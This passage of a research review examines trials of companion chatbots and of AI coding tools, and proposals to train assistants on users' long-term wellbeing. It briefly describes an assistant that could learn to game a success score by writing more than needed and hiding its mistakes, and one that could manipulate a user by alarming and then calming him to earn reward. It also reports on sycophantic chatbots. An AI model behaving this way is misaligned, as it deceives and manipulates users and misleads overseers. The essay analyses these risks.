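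In a Canadian trial, 296 first-term university students spent two weeks texting another student chosen at random, talking to a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Li's *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* describes the trial as preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their plans in advance. The university's own account, UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), says that students who talked to Sam felt less negative afterwards than those who wrote in the journal. But after two weeks, Sam had reduced loneliness no more than the journal had. Only the students who texted another student had become less lonely, by about 9 per cent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

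Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of warmth can't explain the result. Students were more likely to express care in return when they were texting a person. Li suggests that people feel less lonely when they can give support as well as receive it, but the trial didn't test this explanation directly.

In this trial, return visits were an only partly reliable measure of benefit. The students who had texted another student were the group that benefited, and they were the most likely to continue afterwards. But more students continued with Sam than with the journal, although the two had done equally little for loneliness.

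Both trials were small, with 90 to 100 people in each group. They had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of about 0.4 SD, or perhaps 0.3 SD after adjusting for people's starting answers, so they could have missed a modest benefit from a companion chatbot. The Canadian researchers also note that new students have many opportunities to meet people, and that a chatbot may be more useful to someone isolated, such as an elderly person living alone.

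The clearest benefit comes from an app that encourages people to do things away from the screen. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the app, Flourish, in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*. Its chatbot, Sunnie, asks users how they feel, talks with them briefly and then suggests an activity, such as complimenting someone or taking a walk in nature. The researchers randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to either the app or a waiting list for six weeks, and asked the app group to use it at least twice a week.

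By week six, students with the app reported more positive feelings than those on the waiting list. The difference was 0.33 SD, slightly larger than the average effect of psychological interventions on wellbeing. Their loneliness also fell faster and their sense of belonging grew more. Their scores for flourishing, a broad measure that includes meaning and relationships, held steady while the other students' scores fell. The app made no significant difference to negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress.

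The effect may well be smaller in a stricter trial. The students knew whether they had the app, and those on the waiting list were given no other activity, so some of the gain could come from expecting to improve or from taking part in something. The trial tested about a dozen outcomes, and most of the significant results were only just significant. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third advises it and owns shares, although independent colleagues recruited the students and collected the data. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge the lack of an active comparison and call for trials that include one.

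Flourish is meant for students in general, while chatbots such as Therabot treat people with a mental disorder. Results from healthy volunteers are weak evidence of whether these treatment chatbots work.

None of these trials lasted longer than six weeks, but many people use companion chatbots for far longer. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because those users had less contact with people. But this was not an experiment, so people whose friendships were already failing may have turned to a chatbot and become unhappier for reasons unrelated to it. In addition, 63 per cent of users did not return for the second survey, and the researchers' statistical correction may not fully make up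 for their absence.

### Immediate appeal and later outcomes

The table sets early signs of appeal, such as ratings, mood or use, beside the later outcome in six of the trials.

| Trial | Chatbot use | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | People talked longest with the expressive voice | Slightly less lonely than with text, at equal time of use |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Friendly chatbots 11 points more engaging than distant ones | No difference in emotional or social health |
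| Luettgau and colleagues | 20 minutes | Wellbeing 0.09 points lower after discussing a problem than after discussing hobbies | No difference after 2–3 weeks |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | People felt better and better understood with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one | Less satisfied with human contact, by 0.20 SD |
| UBC | 2 weeks | Less negative mood with the chatbot than with a journal | No difference in loneliness |
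| Cachia and colleagues | 6 weeks | Students used the app 3.5 days a week, though asked for only two | More positive feelings than on the waiting list, by 0.33 SD |

Early appeal was a poor guide to which chatbot or activity would leave people better off. At first, the friendly chatbot appealed more than the distant one, the sycophantic one more than the neutral one, and Sam more than the journal. None of the more appealing options brought a detectable gain in later outcomes, though they were usually no worse either. The later result clearly contradicted the early one only in the study of flattery, and only on a single exploratory measure.

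The trials also found, more surprisingly, that talking to a general-purpose chatbot about personal matters was no better for people than talking to it about something else. Personal topics left people slightly lonelier than topics of their own choice in the MIT trial, and slightly worse off emotionally than policy debates in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. In the British advice trial, talking about personal topics did no more for wellbeing than talking about hobbies. The differences were small, and people who have spent weeks examining their problems may rate their wellbeing lower for that reason alone. Still, companies can't assume that more intimate conversations help people more.

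The results differ on whether warmth or flattery affects people's social lives. Kirk and colleagues found no effect on social health, which they measured by loneliness and the size of people's social networks. Ibrahim and colleagues found lower satisfaction with human contact, but no change in the time people spent with others. These findings may be compatible because the trials measured different things. If flattery makes friends seem less rewarding, people might take months to start seeing them less, and a three-week trial would miss that.

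Flourish is the other exception, and the trials can't show whether its design or its weak comparison explains the result. The Canadian chatbot, Sam, might also have looked effective against a waiting list, since doing something every day could have made everyone a little less lonely. But Sam mainly listened, while Flourish's chatbot, Sunnie, sent students to talk to other people, which is what helped in the Canadian trial. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving a third group the same activities as a daily list, with no chatbot.

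## Measuring whether AI tools make programmers more productive

Programmers' work is much better documented than people's moods. Every change to a shared program is recorded with its date and author, and colleagues usually check it before it is added. AI coding tools should therefore be among the easiest products to test for productivity gains using logs, but the main studies' results range from a 19 per cent slowdown to nearly three times as much coding activity. The tools improved between those studies, and the researchers also measured different things.

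### The trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial by the research organisation METR. Sixteen programmers completed 246 tasks in large open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years.

Each programmer listed tasks that needed doing anyway, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported how long they spent on each task, including any corrections after a colleague's review, and usually recorded their screens.

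The order of these steps matters because AI can lead people to write longer code or split one job into several, which raises most counts of output even if no more gets done. Here the programmers defined each job before they knew whether they could use AI, and the researchers measured how long it took to finish.

Tasks took 19 per cent longer when programmers were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Economists and machine learning experts were further off, predicting savings of 39 and 38 per cent respectively.

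The raw averages showed a larger slowdown, of 34 per cent. By chance, the tasks with AI were slightly harder, judging by the programmers' own forecasts, and the 19 per cent figure adjusts for this.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI, and they had less to gain from its help because they knew their projects very well. The projects were large and complex, averaging over a million lines of code. The AI was unreliable and lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. An unfamiliar editor doesn't seem to explain the slowdown, since programmers who used similar editors with and without AI were also slower with AI.

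The result therefore applies to experienced programmers working on mature code with the tools of early 2025. It doesn't show that AI slowed down beginners or people starting new projects, and it is weak evidence about the agents now in use.

### Why the work felt faster

The researchers tested explanations for the slowdown, but not for the programmers' mistaken belief that they had sped up. The programmers knew fairly well which tasks would be long, as their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with how long tasks took. But they misjudged the difference AI made. That is harder to judge because nobody does the same task twice, so a programmer who has just finished one with AI has to imagine how long it would have taken without it.

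The screen recordings suggest one reason they might imagine this badly. With AI, programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible on the screen. Some said the work took less effort, which is easy to mistake for working faster.

Programmers also lose time to an AI in small amounts. The programmers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. A programmer may easily remember the function that the AI wrote in ten seconds and forget the four attempts they threw away.

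METR (2026) surveyed 349 people, including software engineers, researchers and academics, between February and April 2026, and the results show how much the wording of a question can matter. The median respondent said that AI had made them three times as fast. But when METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

Both answers could be true, because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. For instance, a programmer might spend 30 hours a week on her usual work, at her usual speed, and 10 hours using AI to build charts that would have taken her 50 hours by hand. She completes 80 hours' worth of work in 40, so she is twice as fast. But if the charts are only as useful to her team as 15 hours of her usual work, the value of her week has risen from 40 hours of usual work to 45, or about 12 per cent.

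Even the lower answers may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. The trial may have taught them to be realistic, or they may have relied too much on its result. About 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part, so respondents may also have been unusually keen on AI.

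### When programmers won't work without AI

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, in which 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks with newer tools. For the original programmers, tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For the new programmers, tasks took 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include zero.

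METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than it had a year before, but calls its own data very weak evidence of how much. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants surveyed said they had left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it.

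Suppose a programmer has ten equally long tasks. AI would save 10 per cent of the time on six of them and 60 per cent on the other four, for an average of 30 per cent. If she withholds three of those four from the trial, the measured average will be only 17 per cent, even with perfect randomisation and timing.

The Facebook experiments similarly left out the people least willing to give up the platform. In METR's trial, this problem can grow as the tools improve, because people become less willing to risk having to work without them. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Programmers running several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited.

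METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, and trials with fixed tasks that programmers can't choose. It could also assign each person to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would stop people from withholding particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

### Twice as many pull requests

Company records avoid this problem because they cover everyone's ordinary work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double the engineers' productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which is merged into the shared version once approved.

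The researchers had records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

Some of the rise may have had causes other than AI. The researchers therefore compared each developer's output before and after they adopted AI, using colleagues' output in the same month to account for changes that affected everyone. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026. Most of this comes from a correlation between output and accumulated AI use, which could partly arise because developers with more to do use AI more. Two stricter methods gave an average effect of adoption of 14 to 18 per cent, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an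 effect that grows with use.

Adoption also raised output much more in newer code, by 44 per cent in repositories (stores of code) created since 2022 compared with a statistically insignificant 12 per cent in older ones. That fits METR's finding that AI was least helpful where the code was mature and the programmer knew it well, although the newer code at this company also used more modern technology.

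#### Did the developers game the target?

Since the company had announced which number it would count, developers could have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. He and colleagues found that the median pull request instead grew from 35 to 61 lines. New features and bug fixes grew faster than the total, so the increase wasn't mostly routine maintenance. Developers also worked about one more day a month, but this explained at most a fifth of the gain.

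These checks make deliberate gaming unlikely, but they don't show how much the extra code achieved. AI makes it easy to produce long code. In METR's first trial, programmers with AI wrote 47 per cent more lines for each hour they had expected a task to take, although they took longer to finish. A larger pull request may therefore contain more code without representing more work.

The target also left out the work of reviewing changes. Each reviewer handled twice as many pull requests as before. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Human reviewers also commented less, and more often simply approved the changes. Less demanding review lets more changes through, so a count of merged changes can rise without anyone cheating.

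There was no sign of a sudden fall in quality. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures are coarse and miss failures in use and code that will be hard to maintain. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, cites less reassuring data from a vendor that tracks 22,000 developers. Their individual output rose, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster.

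The company's monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, its main AI tool, also rose, from $42 in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. A full account of productivity would have to weigh the extra pull requests against this cost and the reviewers' time.

### From code to finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They matched developers who adopted AI with similar ones and compared how their output changed. Their first measure was commits, or saved batches of changes. Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised commits by 40 per cent. Adding agents that work with the programmer brought the total gain to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 per cent.

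The gains shrank as the work got closer to users. According to MIT Sloan, where Demirer works, developers with AI started 50 per cent more projects and released 30 per cent more versions for people to use. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in new apps but no rise in total use.

They explain this by human bottlenecks. Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and approve it, and faster coding is a poor substitute for that work. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, where 0 would mean that neither could replace the other at all. In a simple version with two equally important inputs, this gives:

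output = (½ × coding⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

Coding and human work both start at 1, so output is also 1. If coding rises by 180 per cent, to 2.8, and human work stays at 1, output rises by only 24 per cent. Even unlimited coding would raise output by no more than 26 per cent. Doubling both inputs would double output.

The flat usage figures are harder to interpret. People have limited time for apps, so a better app may take users from a worse one, and those users benefit even though total use doesn't rise. New apps can also take a while to find users, and marketplaces don't cover software that companies write for themselves. The extra releases may therefore have been useful, but counting commits would still greatly overstate how much more software people were getting.

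The size of the effect also depends on whom a study covers. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) summarises an analysis of 30 million commits by 160,000 developers, which estimated that AI had raised quarterly code contributions by 3.6 per cent. An average that includes people who hardly use AI will be much lower than one for people who use the newest agents.

Each count captures a different stage of the work, and each could be improved without much benefit to anyone.

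| Measure | What it captures | How to improve it without more useful work |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | Speed on a job defined in advance | Pick easy jobs, or skip tests and documentation |
| Lines of code | The amount of text | Accept long-winded code from the AI |
| Commits | Saved batches of changes | Save more often |
| Merged pull requests | Changes that passed review | Split up changes, or approve them unread |
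| Releases | Versions published for users | Publish smaller updates |
| Downloads | Demand for the software | Spend more on advertising |

Downloads are the hardest of these for a programmer to inflate alone, but they depend heavily on things a programmer doesn't control. A company could use pull requests as its main measure and track the thoroughness of human review and failures in use as guardrail metrics. The company would then notice if output rose only because people had stopped checking it.

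### Output today and ability later

None of these counts measures what programmers can do without AI. Suppose a programmer can finish 10 tasks a month alone and 15 with AI. A year later the AI has improved and she finishes 18 with it, but she could now finish only 8 alone. Her employer's records would show a 20 per cent gain, although her output without AI would have fallen by 20 per cent.

That may not matter for skills she never needs again, but someone who supervises an AI has to notice when it is wrong. Denton and colleagues cite the year-long study of cancer specialists whose expertise eroded after early gains. They point out that people need such expertise to write good instructions and correct the results. They also warn that using AI to make up for a missing skill can give people a false sense of competence. The results of Anthropic's panel suggested that a questionnaire might miss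 the loss of skill.

AI doesn't have to erode skills. Denton and colleagues note that older tutoring software improved learning, and that early evidence suggests generative AI can too when it is designed to make learners do enough of the work. The effect probably depends on whether the tool explains a step or just completes it, and counting finished tasks doesn't show which happened.

A trial like METR's can't detect a gradual loss of skill, and such a loss could even make AI look more beneficial. Each programmer does some tasks with AI and some without, so a loss of skill slows the tasks done without AI. Suppose a programmer takes 60 minutes to do a typical task alone and 50 with AI, a saving of 17 per cent. If, after a year of heavy use, she takes 75 minutes alone and still 50 with AI, the measured saving doubles to 33 per cent, even though she is no faster with AI than before. Similarly,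 programmers who refuse to work without AI may do so because the tool has become more useful, because they have become more dependent on it, or both.

To separate the two, researchers would have to assign people, not tasks, to different ways of working for six months or a year, and test everyone with and without AI at the start and end. The unaided tests should include finding faults planted in AI-written code and explaining a program the person recently worked on. Researchers should also record how long people try to solve a hard problem before giving up, since someone may keep a skill but lose the patience to use it. If one group produced more during the study but did worse on the unaided tests at the end, its output would have risen while its ability fell.

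Few programmers would agree to a year without AI, but the trial could let both groups use it and have one group attempt each problem before turning to AI, or work without it one day a week. The trial would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in the final test, or about 200 if scores at the start and end correlate at 0.7. That is many more than took part in either of METR's trials, though a large employer could run a trial of that size.

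### Estimating time saved from transcripts

A cheaper approach is to have a language model read what people did with AI and estimate how much time they saved. None of the studies below shows that a model can correctly estimate a person's productivity gain. The evidence so far suggests that models can roughly rank tasks by how long they take.

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) used Claude to estimate, for each of 100,000 conversations, how long the task would have taken a professional without AI and how long the user spent on it with AI. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and that AI reduced the time by about 80 per cent.

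Anthropic checked the first of these two estimates in two ways. Rewording the question changed the estimates little, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 between versions, but consistent estimates can still be wrong. The stronger check compared Claude's estimates with recorded completion times for 1,000 programming tasks. Given only each task's title and description, Claude produced estimates that had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. Claude tended to overestimate the time for short tasks and underestimate it for long ones.

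These checks concern how long a task takes, not how much time AI saves. Claude's estimates also can't account for what happens after a conversation ends. If a 90-minute task takes 18 minutes in the chat, the saving appears to be 80 per cent, but if the user then spends half an hour checking and correcting the result, the actual saving is 47 per cent. Anthropic acknowledges that it has no real-world validation of the estimates, and that randomised trials have typically found smaller savings.

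METR (2026) tried a similar method on 5,305 transcripts from seven of its own technical staff, who used Claude Code in January 2026. To measure how long people had spent, it counted the ten-minute periods in which they typed a message, rather than having a model guess. A model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work. By this measure, the tasks would have taken between 1.5 and 13 times as long without AI, depending on the person.

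The model's estimates correlated at 0.83 with 34 human estimates, but they were usually higher, often by a factor of two or three. The humans were also guessing, so agreement with them doesn't prove accuracy. Several staff members estimated their own savings for a few days, and all their figures were below the model's. People in the 2025 trial had overestimated how much AI helped them, so there is reason to doubt model estimates that are higher than people's own.

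METR treats the results as a soft upper bound. Time "saved" on work that nobody would otherwise have done doesn't free up any time. One person judged that 3.5 of 8 pull requests, with almost half of the estimated time, were work they wouldn't have done without AI. Anthropic reports that its employees said the same of 27 per cent of their Claude-assisted work.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, applied the method to 41 main contributors to OpenAI's public Codex repository. In spring 2026, 8 per cent of their working days produced code that models estimated would take an engineer more than 24 hours by hand, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. Three models ranked the pull requests almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.95. But for the median pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch had no actual times to compare the estimates with.

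In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), Claude rated the productivity gains that users described in interviews, and the average was 5.1 on a scale from 1 to 7. This score reflects Claude's interpretation of how productive people feel. Anthropic (2026) also had Claude judge whether conversations succeeded, and found a success rate about 5 percentage points higher among people who had joined at least six months earlier. They may have learned to use Claude better, but people who got little from it may also have left before the study.

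A proper check would compare a model's estimates with the results of a randomised trial, which METR suggests as a next step. In the 2025 trial, each programmer completed only about 15 tasks, too few to measure one person's gain reliably. Researchers could test the model's average estimate on a trial of that size, but they would need far more tasks per person to learn whether the model can identify who benefits most.

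Even a validated estimate could fail as a training target. METR had to tell its model to ignore long planning documents and trivial errors that the AI made and then fixed, since both would have inflated the apparent time savings. METR also counted a task as successful if the user moved on without complaint. An assistant trained to raise this score could learn to write more than anyone needed and to make its mistakes hard to notice until after the session.

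## The proposal for an assistant trained on long-term wellbeing

A company that trains a chatbot on ratings, return visits or finished tasks will raise those numbers, whether or not its users end up better off. Anderson and colleagues want companies to train on users' long-term wellbeing instead. In their position paper, they ask every provider of large language models to offer at least one widely accessible mode that is optimised for it and that users switch on themselves.

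The mode would handle advice about relationships, habits, moral questions and hard decisions. It would succeed if, days or weeks after the conversation, users had less regret, steady progress towards their goals, better relationships or more accurate beliefs. The researchers think immediate approval is still a reasonable target for coding, summaries and search.

Users would also pick a role for the assistant. A concierge would do what they ask, a collaborator would think the problem through with them, and a coach would challenge them when it matters. If the assistant disagreed, it would briefly explain why, citing the user's goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it or change its role. The provider would publish what it optimises each role for and run the same wellbeing tests after every major update.

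Two other papers from 2026 make the same diagnosis but different recommendations. Denton and colleagues, who work at Google, divide wellbeing into four parts: thinking skills, relationships, emotional life, and a person's sense of identity and agency. For each part, they compare the immediate benefits of AI with the possible effects of long use, including effects on whole societies, such as less varied ideas or weaker habits of give and take. They don't propose a mode or a training method, and conclude that the field first needs ways to turn long-term studies into something developers can train on.

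*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest, proposing that developers aim for human flourishing at every stage, from choosing the training text to designing the assistant's memory, and let many communities adapt models to their own idea of a good life. It also warns that training towards a single proxy such as happiness or productivity could distort the flourishing it is supposed to serve, since a good life may include struggle and moral conflict. The team includes people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, one of whom also worked on the Google paper, so the agreement between the papers is not entirely independent.

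All three papers argue for training an assistant on long-term wellbeing, but none tests one. Anderson and colleagues come closest to explaining how a company could build it.

### Tracing an outcome back to a reply

The proposal's example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. Suppose a man has been seeing a woman for two months, and she often takes two days to answer his messages. Every few evenings he asks the chatbot whether she is losing interest. It tells him she is probably just busy and he shouldn't overthink it.

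Each of these replies may be sensible on its own, but over six weeks they could keep him from asking her what she wants or admitting to himself that he is unhappy. He would probably approve of each reply on the evening he got it, so training on his ratings would not penalise the pattern.

A survey six weeks later might detect the harm, but it would not show which replies had caused it. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. Suppose he has received 300 replies by then, and he rates his satisfaction with how he handled things from 0 to 10. If the company reinforces every reply that came before a good rating, it will reinforce the bad replies too. The rating also depends on his job, his friends and the woman.

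The effect of a consistent style is much easier to measure than the effect of a single reply. Suppose that each frank reply, given in place of a reassuring one, would raise his final rating by 0.001 points on average, or 0.3 points if all 300 were frank. With a standard deviation of 2 points between people, a 0.3-point change is 0.15 SD, which a randomised trial could detect with about 700 people in each group. To detect the effect of changing one average reply, the trial would need about 63 million people in each group.

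Researchers therefore look for training methods that divide one final reward among the earlier steps, which is how *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes credit assignment. Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of training signal, which differ in cost and in how directly they measure the outcome.

### Scoring each reply

The easiest signal to collect is a set of markers that psychologists have linked to wellbeing and that a company can score on a single reply. These include whether the reply helps the user live with uncertainty instead of settling the question too early, whether it invites them to see the other person's side of a conflict, and whether it comforts them without endorsing their version of events.

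"She's probably just busy" would score badly on all three. A better reply might acknowledge that waiting is hard, say that a two-day silence could mean several things, and ask what she has told him about how she likes to keep in touch. The company could have another language model score millions of such replies without contacting any users.

But the markers are surrogates, and Anderson and colleagues accept that someone must check them against the outcomes that matter. People who see things from several perspectives may be happier in general, but a chatbot that keeps telling users to do so may not make them happier. A chatbot could also learn to end every reply with "How might she see it?", which would score well but soon irritate users. And a marker based on one reply at a time will not detect that a user is asking the same question for the tenth time.

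Laukkonen and colleagues propose early signs too, but they would look for them in the user. They would check whether the user feels more competent, more in control and closer to other people, and whether the user's requests are becoming less impulsive. For practical tasks, they suggest measuring whether the assistant gets the job done while teaching the user to do it alone. These signs are closer to the outcome than the wording of a reply, but harder to collect.

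### Predicting the outcome halfway through

A more expensive signal comes from a value model, which uses the conversation so far to predict how things will turn out for the user. The company would train it on data from past users who had answered a follow-up survey. The company could then reward the assistant whenever the predicted outcome improved, without waiting six weeks for survey results.

Adding rewards for progress towards a goal can teach a program never to reach it. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a simulated bicycle that loses 1 point for every step and earns 100 for reaching its goal. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal. A step towards the goal and a step away now earn a total of 1 point, so the bicycle earns more by circling for ever than by reaching the goal. In a real experiment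 from 1998, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle circled near its starting point for this reason.

Similarly, a chatbot that was rewarded whenever the man felt better, but not penalized when he felt worse, could increase its reward by repeatedly alarming him and then calming him down.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced a form of extra reward that avoids such loops, called potential-based shaping. The designer gives every situation a number Φ, its potential, and adds the change in potential to the ordinary reward:

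new reward = ordinary reward + γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

Here γ is a discount factor, which is 1 if later rewards count as much as earlier ones. The bicycle then gains 3 points for each step forward and loses 3 for each step back, so going round in circles no longer earns points overall.

For the chatbot, Φ could be the value model's current prediction of the final rating minus its prediction at the start. If the model first predicts a 5 and the man eventually gives a 7, the ordinary reward is the 2-point difference, which arrives only at the end. The table shows three unusually important replies. Most others would hardly change the prediction.

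| Event | Predicted rating | Φ | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.0 | 0 | – |
| Chatbot says she is probably busy | 4.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Chatbot asks what she has said she wants | 5.6 | 0.6 | +0.8 |
| Chatbot helps him plan an honest talk with her | 6.4 | 1.4 | +0.8 |
| He gives a rating of 7 | – | 0 | 2 − 1.4 = +0.6 |
| Total | | | +2.0 |

Shaping does not change the total because every intermediate Φ is added once and subtracted once. If he had given a 3, the last line would have been −2 − 1.4 = −3.4 and the total −2, so the final step cancels any credit that came from too high a forecast. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) uses this formula to reward an AI agent turn by turn in conversations whose results can be verified, also without changing the total for each conversation.

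Klassen proves that shaping lowers the long-run value of every action in a given situation by the same amount, Φ. The actions therefore keep their ranking, and the best behaviour stays the best even if Φ is a poor forecast. A good forecast makes learning easier, and the ideal Φ is the true expected outcome.

Shaping gives the system feedback earlier but adds no information about what is good for the user. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for several standard learning methods, shaping has the same effect as starting with better initial estimates of how valuable each action is. If the survey question is a bad measure of wellbeing, a shaped system will learn more quickly to raise that measure. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to specify the long-term goal.

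The guarantee also depends on the user answering the final survey. If the man never replies, the last line of the table is missing and the assistant keeps its 1.4 points, which are only the value model's estimate. Most participants in Anthropic's panel skipped the second survey, although they were paid. A company with a similar response rate would be training mostly on forecasts, which carry the errors of estimating wellbeing from text. Real training also stops well short of the best possible behaviour, so a biased forecast can affect the result even when every user answers.

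### Comparing whole histories

The signal that takes the most resources to collect comes from complete histories rather than forecasts. The company collects these histories, each covering weeks of conversations, along with what the user said afterwards. It then trains the assistant to prefer histories that ended in clarity or low regret over those that ended with "I wish I'd seen it sooner".

For the man in the example, the company might compare his six weeks with those of a similar user whose chatbot had encouraged an early, honest talk. It wouldn't need to know which of the 300 replies had made the difference. But if the other user did better, it may be because they had met someone keener. If frankness improves the final rating by 0.15 SD, the user with the frank chatbot will have the better outcome in only about 54 per cent of random pairs. Thousands of pairs would reveal the difference,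 provided the company assigned the chatbot styles at random.

Anderson and colleagues would combine these signals with separate targets for helpfulness, truthfulness and the user's control over decisions, and set limits on unjustified agreement and manipulation. They would also add constraints to protect other people, such as the woman in this case, because advice that left the man with no regrets could still lead him to treat her badly.

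### Noise and privacy

One objection is that delayed outcomes are too noisy to train on. Anderson and colleagues concede that follow-up answers may be sparse and biased. They reply that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which also affect people's lives and which nobody checks against wellbeing.

That is a good reason to collect the answers, but a weaker reason to train on them, because averaging over many users removes random noise but not the bias from missing answers. Training on delayed answers also has technical limits. *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) has a model predict the total reward at the end and uses the model's internal attention weights to estimate what each step contributed. According to the paper, current methods cannot feasibly recover the true immediate rewards from delayed ones alone, so these estimates are a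 substitute. For now, companies could more safely use delayed answers to choose between a few finished versions of an assistant, because that requires only group averages.

The privacy objection is that a company would have to link intimate conversations to later facts about people's lives. The proposed remedy is to let users opt in, collect as little data as possible and build in protections for it. How much data the company needs depends on the use. To compare two versions of the assistant, it needs only a record of which version each person used and one answer from them six weeks later. To build a value model or compare conversation histories, it needs to keep the conversations themselves for weeks and match them to the answers.

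The mode would also check for patterns such as repeated requests for reassurance, lost sleep or growing dependence on the assistant, so that it could slow the conversation down or suggest outside help. That could protect some users from serious harm, but it would mean monitoring users even if nobody sends a survey.

### The law on inferring emotions

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers only inference from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, because that is how the Act defines emotion recognition.

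The European Commission's guidelines on the ban therefore exclude sentiment analysis of written text, although they count the way someone types as biometric. An employer may not use a chatbot to infer an employee's mood from her tone of voice, but the ban does not stop the employer from using one to infer it from the words she writes. In settings the ban does not cover, the Act allows emotion recognition from biometric data but requires whoever uses the system to inform the people exposed to it.

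European data protection law still covers inferences drawn from text about an identifiable person, and a company that processes information about someone's mental health generally needs explicit consent or another specific legal ground. The AI Act also prohibits manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm, whether or not the system infers emotions. A voluntary survey avoids part of the problem because people report how they feel, so the company doesn't have to infer it.

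### Paternalism and product design

People disagree about what makes a life go well, so a company that trains for wellbeing must take sides. The man's assistant might treat his patience as avoidance, while he sees it as kindness. Anderson and colleagues answer that users would choose the mode, see its reasons and be able to switch it off. They admit that this doesn't remove all paternalism, because defaults, labels and menu design also steer people.

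Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish guidance that people consent to from goals that experts impose on them. They compare a good assistant to a doctor or lawyer, whose clients hire them for their judgement but make the final decision themselves. But they do not specify when an assistant may resist what the user currently wants in favour of what it believes is good for the user in the long term.

Letting users choose also has a practical drawback, because the people who most need a challenging assistant may be the least likely to choose one. In the study of flattery by Ibrahim and colleagues, most people wanted to keep the sycophantic chatbot. An opt-in mode could work well for its users and still fail to prevent most of the harm.

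Another objection is that companies don't need to retrain models. They could instead add roles, reminders to take a break and prompts to talk to a friend, which are quicker to test and easier to reverse. Anderson and colleagues reply that a model trained for approval will continue to counteract such features, and that later updates may gradually weaken them. The trial by Kirk and colleagues offers some support for this reply, since written instructions controlled a model's style less reliably than changes to its internal calculations did.

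The Flourish app produced the best wellbeing result in the recent chatbot trials without a model trained on delayed outcomes. This is weak evidence that product design can improve wellbeing, but there is no evidence so far that training on long-term wellbeing does.

### When the assistant changes the person who judges it

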